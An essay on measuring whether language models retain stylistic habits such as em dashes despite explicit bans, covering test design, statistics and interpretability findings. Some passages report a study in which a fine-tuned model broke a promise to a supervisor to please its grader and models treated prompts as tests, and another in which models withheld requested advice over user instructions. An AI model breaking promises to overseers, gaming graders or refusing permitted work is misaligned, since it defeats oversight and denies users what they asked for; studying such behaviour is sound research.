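Testing these predictions on a language model requires only a set of writing tasks, an instruction banning the habit, and a way to count how often the habit still appears. Most of the work is ruling out more mundane explanations for the results.

### Measuring the default and residual rates

The test should target a stylistic feature that a program can count. The em dash is ideal because it is a single character, and a fixed phrase is nearly as easy to count. A sentence pattern such as "not X but Y" needs a classifier, and the tester has to check a sample of its labels by hand. The tester should count substitutes, such as the double hyphen, separately.

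The tester finds the default rate of a feature, such as em dashes, by giving the model tasks that don't mention it, each in a fresh conversation with the same sampling settings. Some essays have more places where a dash could go than others, so the tester divides the number of em dashes by a rough measure of those places, such as the number of punctuation marks inside sentences, including commas, colons, semicolons, brackets and dashes. If the model hardly ever uses em dashes by default, it has no em dash habit to test.

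The tester then writes an instruction that explicitly bans the feature, such as "Do not use em dashes anywhere in your answer, including headings." "Write plainly" is too vague, because a model could follow it and still use em dashes. Trying two or three wordings helps show whether a failure comes from the model or from one badly worded instruction.

The model also has to understand the ban. In a separate conversation, the tester can give it passages by other writers, some with em dashes and some with only hyphens and en dashes, and ask it to mark every violation. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) similarly separated what models can do from what they do. They asked models to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that the models could repeat. They also tested how well the same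 models estimated a block's height when that was the whole task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards something else, so a poor tower didn't always mean the model couldn't measure.

If a model told not to use dashes marks 98 of 100 in other people's text but leaves them in its own, it probably hasn't misunderstood the instruction. But spotting a dash is easier than writing without one, so the test should also ask the model to rewrite single sentences without their dashes. Consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

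The tester waits until then to rerun the original tasks with the ban and measure the residual rate. A parallel run should ban something else, such as semicolons, because a model that ignores both bans may be bad at following bans in general.

### What to vary

Longer essays are more likely to contain a banned dash even if the chance per sentence stays constant. At 0.5% per sentence, about 10% of 20-sentence essays and 39% of 100-sentence essays will contain at least one. Measuring whether the rate per opportunity rises as the essay goes on is more useful. A rise would still be ambiguous, because each dash becomes part of the text the model is continuing and may make another more likely. Looking only at where the first violation falls in each essay avoids this ambiguity. Everitt and colleagues had a similar problem with models that got stuck in a loop of repeated measurements, which looked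 like persistence.

The thinking allowance is the nearest match to a person's preparation time, but not a very close one. Many models write working notes before they answer, and developers can often limit their length. Hardwick's participants got their extra time just before the key press, whereas a model does its extra work before the first word of the essay and then uses about as much computation on each token as it would with a smaller allowance. A closer match might be to have the model draft the essay in its notes, search the draft for dashes and copy out a clean version. If a larger allowance makes no difference, the tester should check whether the model used it and whether the ban appears in its notes.

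If using em dashes is a habit, the model should produce more of them despite a ban in genres where it has often used them before. But it probably also uses more of them in those genres when there is no ban. The test therefore has to compare how much the ban reduces em dash use in each genre, not just how many dashes remain.

The position of the instruction can matter as well. In one side experiment, Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preferences in the prompt. Unfinished versions of o3 responded most strongly when the preferences were in the user's message, and GPT-5.5 when they were in the developer's message. A tester who tried only one position could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

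The most direct test of practice compares checkpoints, which are saved versions of the same model from different points in training. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the comparison should start after supervised fine-tuning but before preference tuning. Training can also change how well a model follows instructions in general. Højmark and colleagues found that a late o3 checkpoint was less responsive than an early one on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Comparing the em dash results with those for the semicolon ban shows how much of any change is specific to the em dash.

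### A worked example

Suppose a tester collects 100 essays from each checkpoint without the ban and 100 with it, and each essay has 50 punctuation marks inside its sentences. That makes 5,000 openings per condition. If d is the share of openings filled by em dashes without the ban and r is the share with it, the strength of the ban is

b = ln[d / (1 − d)] − ln[r / (1 − r)]

If the ban works equally well at every opening, b is roughly how much the ban lowers the em dash's logit relative to the alternatives. The table shows one invented result for the earlier checkpoint and two possible results for the later one.

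| Checkpoint | Dashes without the ban | Dashes with the ban | Strength of the ban (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 250 (5%) | 15 (0.3%) | 2.9 |
| After preference tuning, result A | 750 (15%) | 50 (1%) | 2.9 |
| After preference tuning, result B | 750 (15%) | 150 (3%) | 1.7 |

In result A, the residual rate more than triples, but only because the default rate is higher. The em dash ban is as strong as before, so the increase isn't evidence of a stronger habit. In result B, the em dash ban is weaker. If the semicolon ban has not also weakened, then preference tuning has made the em dash harder to suppress than its probability alone would predict, and habit becomes a plausible explanation.

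With 15 dashes in one of the counts, chance could move the first estimate of b by about 0.5 in either direction. A drop from 2.9 to 1.7 would stand out, but a drop to 2.5 would not. The margin is wider if the dashes cluster in a few essays. The tester can estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole essays.

Users notice whether an essay contains a banned dash more than they notice the rate per punctuation mark. If 0.3% of punctuation marks are still banned dashes and each essay has 50 marks, about 14% of essays (1 − 0.997^50) will contain at least one. If the tester had stopped after 20 essays, the chance of seeing no violations would have been about 5%.

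The same arithmetic gives the limit on any zero count. If n essays contain no violations, the highest true rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 20 essays without a violation, the upper limit p on the violation rate is about 14%, or 15% by the common shortcut 3/n. The model could therefore still break the ban in about one essay in seven. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 essays without a violation.

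A zero also breaks the formula for b, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem in their measure by, in effect, adding one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it. Zero out of 20 then becomes 1 out of 22, or 4.5%, so the imaginary answers have a lot of influence in such a small sample.

### Why a ban is closer to remapping

When a user bans the em dash, the model has to use something else where it would have put one. Hardwick's participants faced a similar problem when a familiar letter suddenly required a different key. In a devaluation test, people learn that an outcome has lost its value and must work out which response to give up, whereas a ban names the response directly. Obeying the ban shows that a model can follow a rule about em dashes, but not why it was using them.

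Remapping is a closer match when the instruction names a replacement, as in "use a comma or a full stop instead". It is a poorer match for features that leave no gap when removed. A model that normally ends with an offer of further help can just stop earlier, which is more like withholding a key press. Rafei and colleagues cite research in which remapping and devaluation each gave reliable results but did not agree with each other, apparently because replacing a response and withholding one make different demands. The same may be true in models, so a tester should report features like the em dash separately from features like the closing offer.

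### Changing what the model believes its style achieves

A devaluation test for a language model would leave the ban out and change what the model believes its style achieves. The nearest existing design is the reward-seeking experiment in which documents about invented preferences changed a model's beliefs about its grader. In a shorter account of it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the grader gap as

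Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is another party. The first term is how often a copy uses f after learning that G prefers f and D prefers ¬f, and the second is the same rate for the copy that learned the reverse.

The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, including style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals. The documents covered the choice between comprehensions and loops, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when something goes wrong. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, because the copies might then have simply imitated that behavior.

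Teaching one preference at a time did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must want them too, and used them. Giving two parties opposing preferences prevents this inference.

Højmark and colleagues took four o3 checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run, made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, and averaged the gaps over 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

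They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than code style. To get the permissions it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a particular editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same checkpoint had before it was given any documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. This is a good reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

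This sensitivity points to a goal rather than a habit. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a habit triggered by cues in those tasks should have produced much the same behaviour in both. Instead, the behaviour followed what each copy had learned about the grader. Every copy read documents praising both styles, and the gaps stayed small when neither party was the grader, so praise alone doesn't explain the difference.

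*Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour, knowledge of the outcome and desire for it. Højmark and colleagues changed which style leads to the grader's approval, which concerns knowledge rather than desire, so their experiment was not strictly a devaluation. A true devaluation would keep the style the grader approves the same but make its approval worthless, for example with documents reporting that OpenAI had stopped using its scores.

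A small gap would be much weaker evidence for a habit than a large gap is against one. On the promise-breaking task, the open model Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code that handled errors, whatever its documents had taught. Its reasoning mentioned the taught preferences in only about 1% of those answers, so it may never have applied the lesson to the task. Vázquez-Millán's participants who still wanted the devalued treasure posed a similar problem. A tester needs to check both that the model has learned the new belief, which a direct question can show, and that the belief comes up while the model is writing.

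Stating the new belief in the prompt would take much less effort. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and the o3 checkpoints again moved towards the grader's preference. But the early checkpoint often moved more than the late one, and the models frequently ignored the preferences without a hint to consider them. In some transcripts, a model treated the stated conflict as a test and chose its answer accordingly. The team concluded that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by it. That conclusion depends partly on the ranking from the fine-tuned copies, which the team's checks on models with known loyalties give some reason to trust.

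Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, varied how much a model valued the outcome at stake in the prompt and found no effect on the quality of its writing. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, to find which outcomes each model ranked highly. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. The language models that judged the entries did not see which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entries written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

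That result does not establish a habit, even though insensitivity to outcomes defines one. Nothing suggests that the models had ever learned to write well in order to bring about such outcomes, so the study had no link between action and outcome to test. Its controls are more useful. A direct plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and harmful outcomes made it worse, so the tasks and judges could detect a change when there was one. A devaluation test that finds no change needs a control like this before anyone calls the behaviour a habit.

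A test of em dashes could teach one copy of a model that graders reward them and readers dislike them, and teach another copy the reverse. Neither copy would be told to avoid them. If both used em dashes equally often, even though both recalled the lesson while writing, that would be stronger evidence of habit than if the model had broken a ban on them. If one used them more often, the model's use of them would depend at least partly on what it expects them to achieve.

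### Is the comparison with habits fair?

One objection is that psychologists have evidence for partly separate habit and goal-directed systems in the brain, whereas nobody has identified a separate habit controller in an ordinary language model. Engineers can add one, as Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did for simulated people in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*. Their system has a habit controller that looks up actions in a store of cues and responses, a goal-directed controller that predicts consequences, and an arbiter that weighs the two. Someone could switch off that habit controller, but an ordinary language model uses the same weights to produce an em dash and to process the instruction banning it.

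The behavioural definition of habit doesn't require a separate controller. *Hierarchical Action Control* classifies actions by whether they respond when an outcome's cause or value changes, and that test works regardless of what produces the behaviour. Adams and Dickinson could identify goal-directed lever pressing without looking inside the rat. But if "habit" only describes a pattern of behaviour, finding one in a model gives no reason to expect a circuit that an engineer could remove without affecting anything else.

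A harder objection is that adding the ban changes the context that is supposed to cue the habit. In a human experiment, the instruction comes first, and the familiar letter then appears on the screen unchanged. A language model receives the ban and the essay so far as one sequence of tokens, and every token can affect how it processes the later ones. If em dashes become rarer, the ban may have overridden the habit, or it may have made the context less familiar.

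A tester with access to token probabilities can keep the nearby text fixed. The tester takes an essay written without the em dash ban, cuts it off just before its first em dash, places the ban above it, and measures how probable the em dash still is. Repeating this with an irrelevant instruction of the same length shows how much of the change in probability comes from simply adding text. This doesn't fully separate the instruction from the cue, but people also keep an instruction in mind while they respond to a cue, and psychologists don't usually abandon the test for that reason.

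## What models do when told to drop a punctuation mark or phrase

Two studies from 2026 counted how often models kept using a stylistic feature after a prompt told them not to. Freeburg counted em dashes, and Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted phrases like "not X but Y". Both studies are small, and neither tests an unrelated ban for comparison or checks that the models understood the instruction. But both compare how often the feature appears with and without the instruction, so they give some idea of how much the instruction achieves.

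### A ban that left out the em dash and one that named it

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set without restrictions and another with the instruction to write flowing prose without markdown formatting. That produced about 10,000 words per model in each condition, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics because Google limited requests.

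This instruction did not mention em dashes, and its effect on them varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, a drop of 14%, and DeepSeek V3 went from 6.95 to 5.41, a drop of 22%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 to 0.19, a drop of 98%. The rate fell by 84% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 35% in GPT-4o, and hardly changed in GPT-4o Mini. The two Llama models used no em dashes in either condition.

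Claude Opus did more than the instruction required. It may have treated the list of forbidden formatting as a request for a plainer style overall, which many users would want.

In a second study, Freeburg reran four of the models and added a third condition, which put "Do not use em dashes" after the ban on markdown. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words, with the reduction from the unrestricted rate in brackets.

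| Model | No restrictions | Markdown ban | Markdown and em dash bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 (29%) | 3.86 (66%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 (45%) | 1.57 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 (98%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 (80%) | 0.00 (100%) |

When the prompt explicitly banned em dashes instead of only banning markdown, GPT-4.1 used about half as many and DeepSeek V3 a third as many. This suggests that the models had kept many of their em dashes because the markdown ban didn't mention them. But they also failed to fully follow the explicit ban, and a 1,000-word essay by GPT-4.1 still contained about four em dashes on average.

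DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes at almost the same rate by default, but only Claude Opus stopped completely when told to, so a high default rate doesn't make a feature hard to suppress in every model. If failed suppression were the whole explanation and a ban lowered the em dash's logit by the same amount in each model, the two should have ended up with similar rates. Either the instruction had more influence on Claude Opus or the habit was harder to suppress in DeepSeek V3, and these counts can't show which.

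The measure b from the worked example roughly quantifies the difference. When em dashes fill only a small share of the possible openings, b is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the default rate to the residual rate. It is about 1.1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.7 for DeepSeek V3. Claude Opus has no exact value because its residual count was zero. If the second study collected about as much text as the first, a zero count is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 per 1,000 words, so b would be at least 3.3.

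The zero for GPT-5.4 is less informative because the model hardly used em dashes to begin with. Without a ban, it would produce seven or eight in 10,000 words. If the ban worked only as well as it did on GPT-4.1, two or three would remain on average, and there would be none about 8% of the time.

Freeburg argues that how much the tendency persists despite the ban reflects how deeply preference tuning has embedded it. This may be true, but the study doesn't measure depth separately, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1's tendency is deeply embedded is that it persisted despite the ban.

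### How far to trust the counts

The reductions in the table are approximate. Both studies included unrestricted essays and essays written under a markdown ban, but the ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes by 14% in the first study and 29% in the second, and DeepSeek V3's by 22% and 45%. Chance could produce differences this large, because each condition had few essays and they varied a lot. Freeburg also left each company's sampling settings at their defaults, so these settings may have differed between models.

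No condition banned the em dash alone, and none banned a different punctuation mark, so GPT-4.1 might have been just as bad at avoiding semicolons. Freeburg checked that the Llama models weren't using double hyphens or en dashes instead, but doesn't report checking this for the models told to avoid em dashes.

Whether these models overuse em dashes depends on which human writing they are compared with. Freeburg found an average of 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words in eight published essays by human writers, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 slightly exceeded that average even when told not to use em dashes, but its unrestricted rate was within the writers' range. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, used older emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages as their human baseline. They found no more than 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words in any of the four collections, while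 the default rates of 18 recent models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. The residual rate needs no human baseline, because any em dash is a violation when the user has asked for none.

### Longer essays

Freeburg also asked four models for 5,000-word essays on three topics. Without restrictions, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words. Under the explicit ban it used 6.97, or about 65 in the 9,331 words it wrote. The ban cut the rate by half, compared with two thirds in the shorter essays.

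Freeburg's explanation is that longer texts need more transitions and so offer more places for an em dash. That would raise the total number of em dashes, but it would raise the number per 1,000 words only if long essays also had more transitions per paragraph. Freeburg doesn't report where in the essays the em dashes fell, so the counts can't show whether the ban lost influence as the text went on. With only three topics, the choice of topics could also have affected the result.

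A model can obey a ban on em dashes even in long text. Claude Opus 4.6 used 12.91 em dashes per 1,000 words in unrestricted long essays and none under either ban.

### The ChatGPT announcement

Ordinary users had the same problem. According to Freeburg, people have treated frequent em dashes as a sign of machine writing since chatbots spread in late 2022. When Altman announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would follow custom instructions not to use em dashes, he called it a "small-but-happy win". OpenAI was more cautious on Threads. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, the company said only that ChatGPT was "better at not using em dashes" when users told it not to.

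Gizmodo connects the change to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released and promoted as better at following instructions. The default stayed the same, so users who didn't add the ban saw no benefit. Some users who had added it replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes. These examples show that the fix was incomplete, but not how often it failed, because users for whom it worked had less reason to reply.

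OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained an em dash. This is poor evidence of a failed instruction, because Gizmodo doesn't say that the prompt banned em dashes, and an apology for overusing them is a natural place to include one.

Freeburg's second study included an OpenAI model from before the announcement, GPT-4.1, and one newer than GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4. The residual rate fell from 3.86 for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.4, but the default rate also fell, from 11.51 to 0.75. By March 2026, OpenAI's newest model was using few em dashes even without being told to avoid them.

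### A banned turn of phrase

Boggia studied epanorthosis, the classical name for correcting one's own words, often to replace them with something grander. One of Boggia's examples is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia wrote a detector for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the version split across two sentences.

Boggia first measured how often Claude Haiku (the smallest of the three), Sonnet and Opus used the pattern by default in English. The table shows instances per 10,000 words. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if models and people used the pattern equally often.

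| Genre | People | Models | Models ÷ people | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

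Boggia concludes that the models use the pattern too much in speeches and too little in informal answers. But a strict correction for seven comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007, and no genre comes close. Boggia acknowledges this and calls the results suggestive. The human texts also come from a different period than the models' texts. The argumentative sample is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and the speeches include addresses by Jefferson and Lincoln.

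The detector adds a larger uncertainty. Two annotators checked an Italian version and accepted 82% of the phrases it flagged in text by models, but only 17% in text by people, who often use the same words for an ordinary contrast. If the English detector has the same weakness, the real difference in speeches could be closer to elevenfold than twofold. In informal answers, the corrected rates would be about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, so the models' apparent underuse would almost disappear. This calculation ignores phrases the detector misses, and the 82% comes from only 26 passages. Still, it suggests that phrase counts need to be checked separately on each kind of text.

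Boggia then had the same three sizes of Claude write speeches, argumentative essays and promotional texts on four topics, this time in Italian. They wrote with and without an added line of instruction to write affirmatively and avoid phrases that reject one description in favour of a stronger one. The line included examples. Each row compares twelve texts written with the instruction and twelve without it, again in instances per 10,000 words.

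| Genre | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The reduction in argumentative essays is fairly convincing despite the small sample. The reduction in speeches would no longer be statistically significant after a strict correction for three comparisons, and the one in promotional texts could easily be chance. The detector also counted "not only X but Y", which wasn't among the instruction's examples, so some of the remaining instances may not have been clear violations.

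With the instruction, Sonnet's and Opus's rates dropped to zero, while Haiku's roughly halved. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still produced about 50 instances per 10,000 words in argumentative essays, compared with a human rate of about 12 for Italian argument. Boggia says that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, but that is true only of their average.

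In Boggia's English speeches, Opus used the pattern most (46 instances per 10,000 words), followed by Sonnet (37) and Haiku (15). If a stronger tendency were always harder to override, Haiku should have followed the instruction most reliably. The comparison is imperfect because the languages differ, but it agrees with Freeburg's finding that two models with the same default rate can respond very differently to a ban.

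Boggia's instruction also included what to do instead, which makes it closer to response remapping than Freeburg's plain ban. The two studies used different models and features, so comparing them can't show whether offering a replacement helped.

### Bans on ordinary words

Models are usually good at avoiding a single word. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with between one and twelve requirements that a program could check. When the only requirement was to avoid a particular word, the models succeeded about 98% of the time. Across all the tasks that included such a ban, they succeeded about 90% of the time. When the only requirement was to avoid a fairly common letter, they succeeded just 47% of the time. Part of the difference is that a writer might not have used the forbidden word anyway, whereas banning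 a common letter rules out much of the vocabulary. A high score for avoiding words is therefore weak evidence that a model can stop using a punctuation mark it normally uses in every paragraph.

The game Taboo is a harder test, because players must describe a word without using the terms that come to mind first. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models that hadn't been told which words were forbidden avoided them in only 25% to 34% of their descriptions. They did much better when given the list. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, it no longer used the forbidden words themselves, and its only errors were related forms of them. This fits the prediction that preparation reduces intrusions, although checking a short description is easier than checking an essay.

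Obeying a ban can also make the answer worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told seven models to avoid features such as commas, colons or the word "the". The models obeyed most of these bans more than 90% of the time, but a model that compared their answers with unrestricted ones rated them 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Ten human evaluators saw similar losses in the three models they assessed. In one example, a ban on commas cut an answer by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

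Three of the models did better when they first wrote freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the". They kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when they had to obey the ban from the start. Avoiding em dashes should harm the writing less than avoiding commas, because em dashes are rarer and easier to replace. But neither Freeburg nor Boggia measured quality, so the zeros in their tables don't show that the essays were still good.

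### Adopting a style and refusing an instruction

A request to adopt a style is different from a request to drop one. In Jalal-Kamali (2026), *From Behavior to Mechanism*, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 20 prompts with and without a request for a particular style. Each model used the style in at least 18 of the 20 answers when asked, and in at most five when not asked. The other models were told to judge each answer by its dominant style, and an answer with one sentence in the wrong style could still count as a full match. By that standard, an essay with a few forbidden em dashes might also pass.

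The style prompts were only a check on Jalal-Kamali's main experiment, which included instructions to leave ethical considerations out of practical advice. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted in 25 of 100 cases and GPT-5 in 21, while the other four models together resisted once in 400 cases. Claude Opus usually gave the advice but objected to the instruction, and GPT-5 usually rejected the instruction and withheld the advice. Either way, the user could see that the model was not simply complying. The forum user's ChatGPT, by contrast, agreed to avoid em dashes and then used them, which looks more like a slip than a refusal.

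### Which models still resist

In Freeburg's second study, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept using em dashes despite an explicit ban, while two newer models stopped. In Boggia's trial, only the smallest model failed to drop the forbidden phrases. Some models did resist style instructions, but this resistance seems to have declined in newer models.

The decline may reflect a general improvement in following instructions. In Vasileva's tests, the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement rose from 19% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for GPT-5.5, and from 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for Claude Opus 4.7. This improvement should also make models better at avoiding em dashes when told to, even if their underlying tendency to use them is as strong as before.

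Default rates have also changed, which affects which bans are worth testing. GPT-6 Astra uses few em dashes but often states what things are not, so a ban on such negations would test it harder than a ban on em dashes.

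## Why an understood instruction can fail

Freeburg's explicit ban clearly affected GPT-4.1's output, but it removed only about two thirds of the em dashes. Counts like these can't show why the rest remained, and outsiders can't inspect the model because OpenAI does not release its weights. In the study of forbidden words, Rana could examine the internals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because its weights are public.

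### How often a likely word breaks through

Rana's 2,500 prompts came in five groups of 500: idioms with the last word missing, facts, everyday knowledge, short descriptions with one clear best word, and surreal sentences. Another language model answered every prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched. Each prompt had two versions that asked for exactly one English word, and the second also forbade the expected word by name.

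Rana calculates a word's semantic pressure, its probability without the ban, as follows:

P0 = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(end | prompt, v)

The sum covers the word's forms v, with and without capitals or a leading space. The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris".

The model answered each prompt 16 times with the ban in place, which produced 40,000 answers. Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer contains the forbidden word:

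p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6%. At 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 39%. The table compares the curve's value at the middle of each range with what the model did.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | Curve at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
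| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The curve fits the averages fairly well but predicts single prompts poorly, because prompts with the same pressure can have very different violation rates. Higher pressure makes a violation more likely, but other factors also affect which prompts fail. Even in the highest pressure range, the model obeyed the ban in more than half of its answers.

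### Where the ban takes hold

To compare failures with successes, Rana had the model answer each prompt once more, always choosing the most probable token. If that answer contained the forbidden word, the prompt counted as a failure. The high-pressure prompts produced 438 failures and 465 successes. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes, but only 0.19 in the failures.

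The 44% in the table mostly combines prompts where the ban nearly eliminates the word with prompts where it makes little difference, so it doesn't describe a typical prompt on which the ban half works. Part of the gap between these groups follows from the definition, since a word whose probability has collapsed can't be the most probable answer, but the definition doesn't require so large a gap.

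In the 942 low-pressure successes, the word was already unlikely and the ban lowered its probability by 0.02, but in the 62 failures, the ban raised it by 0.41. The ban therefore barely changed the word's average probability across all the low-pressure prompts.

Rana then looked for the point inside the model where failures and successes part ways. The model processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each layer adds something to an internal state called the residual stream. A technique known as the logit lens converts the state after any layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Through layer 21, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero in every condition. It then rose steeply. For high-pressure prompts without the ban, it reached 0.94 in the later failures and 0.93 in the later successes. With the ban, it still reached 0.86 in the failures, whereas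 in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22. (The logit lens follows only the word's first token, which other words may share, so 0.22 overstates the chance of the whole word.)

In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the state at the current position. In the last layer, the feed-forward network increased the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in high-pressure failures and by 9.7 in successes. Attention reduced it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly the same in both groups. The failures therefore differ from the successes mainly in how strongly the feed-forward network promotes the word despite the ban.

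These are correlations, so Rana also intervened using activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. For 250 prompts, Rana replaced the residual stream at the point of answering, one layer at a time, with that from the run without the ban. This had no effect up to layer 17. When the model had originally obeyed the ban, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

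A swap at layer 27 was bound to have a large effect. Only the conversion to probabilities follows that layer, so the swap restores the answer the model would have given without the ban. Swaps at layers 24 and 25 are more informative. They raised the word's probability by no more than 0.07, presumably because the last two layers could still retrieve the ban from the earlier text and apply it again. So when the model obeys the ban, much of the suppression seems to happen very late.

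In failures, the same swaps lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had pushed the model towards the word. But Rana sampled patching prompts equally from each pressure range, so low-pressure failures, where the ban often backfired, were overrepresented. In the full set, 70% of failures were high-pressure, and in those the ban usually helped a little.

### Does naming the word bring it out?

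Telling a model not to use a word might make it more likely to use that word, because the instruction puts the word into the text that the model is continuing. This effect is known as priming. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Rana tested for two signs of priming.

In 90% of failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word inside the instruction than to the words "Do not", but the same thing happened in 93% of successes. This pattern can't explain why the model disobeys, because it is about as common when the model obeys. The first version of Rana's paper had sorted failures into types without checking how often the signs of each type appeared in successes.

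The evidence for the second sign was stronger. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure, and in the remaining third it changed little. Priming does occur in this model, but most failures look more like weak suppression.

Other researchers disagree about how much bans backfire. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it, and traces the effect to a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept was easiest to detect in the model's internal state after a plain mention, somewhat harder after a ban, and much harder when the prompt left it out. A banned concept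 thus stays active inside the model, but perhaps only because the prompt mentions it, and the ban partly counteracts the effect of the mention. Both results could be correct, since the first study measured how likely the model was to produce the word and the second measured the model's internal state.

### An instruction that loses to another

A model can also fail to follow an instruction that it follows easily in other circumstances. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to write in JSON (a data format) and another to write in plain prose. When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system message contained one and the user's message the other, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of cases.

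Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal state just before it began to answer. The classifier predicted which instruction Llama would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing and which instruction was in which message reached 80%. The result doesn't show that Llama understood the instruction it didn't follow, because the classifier predicts the outcome, and any model about to write JSON must somehow encode that it will do so.

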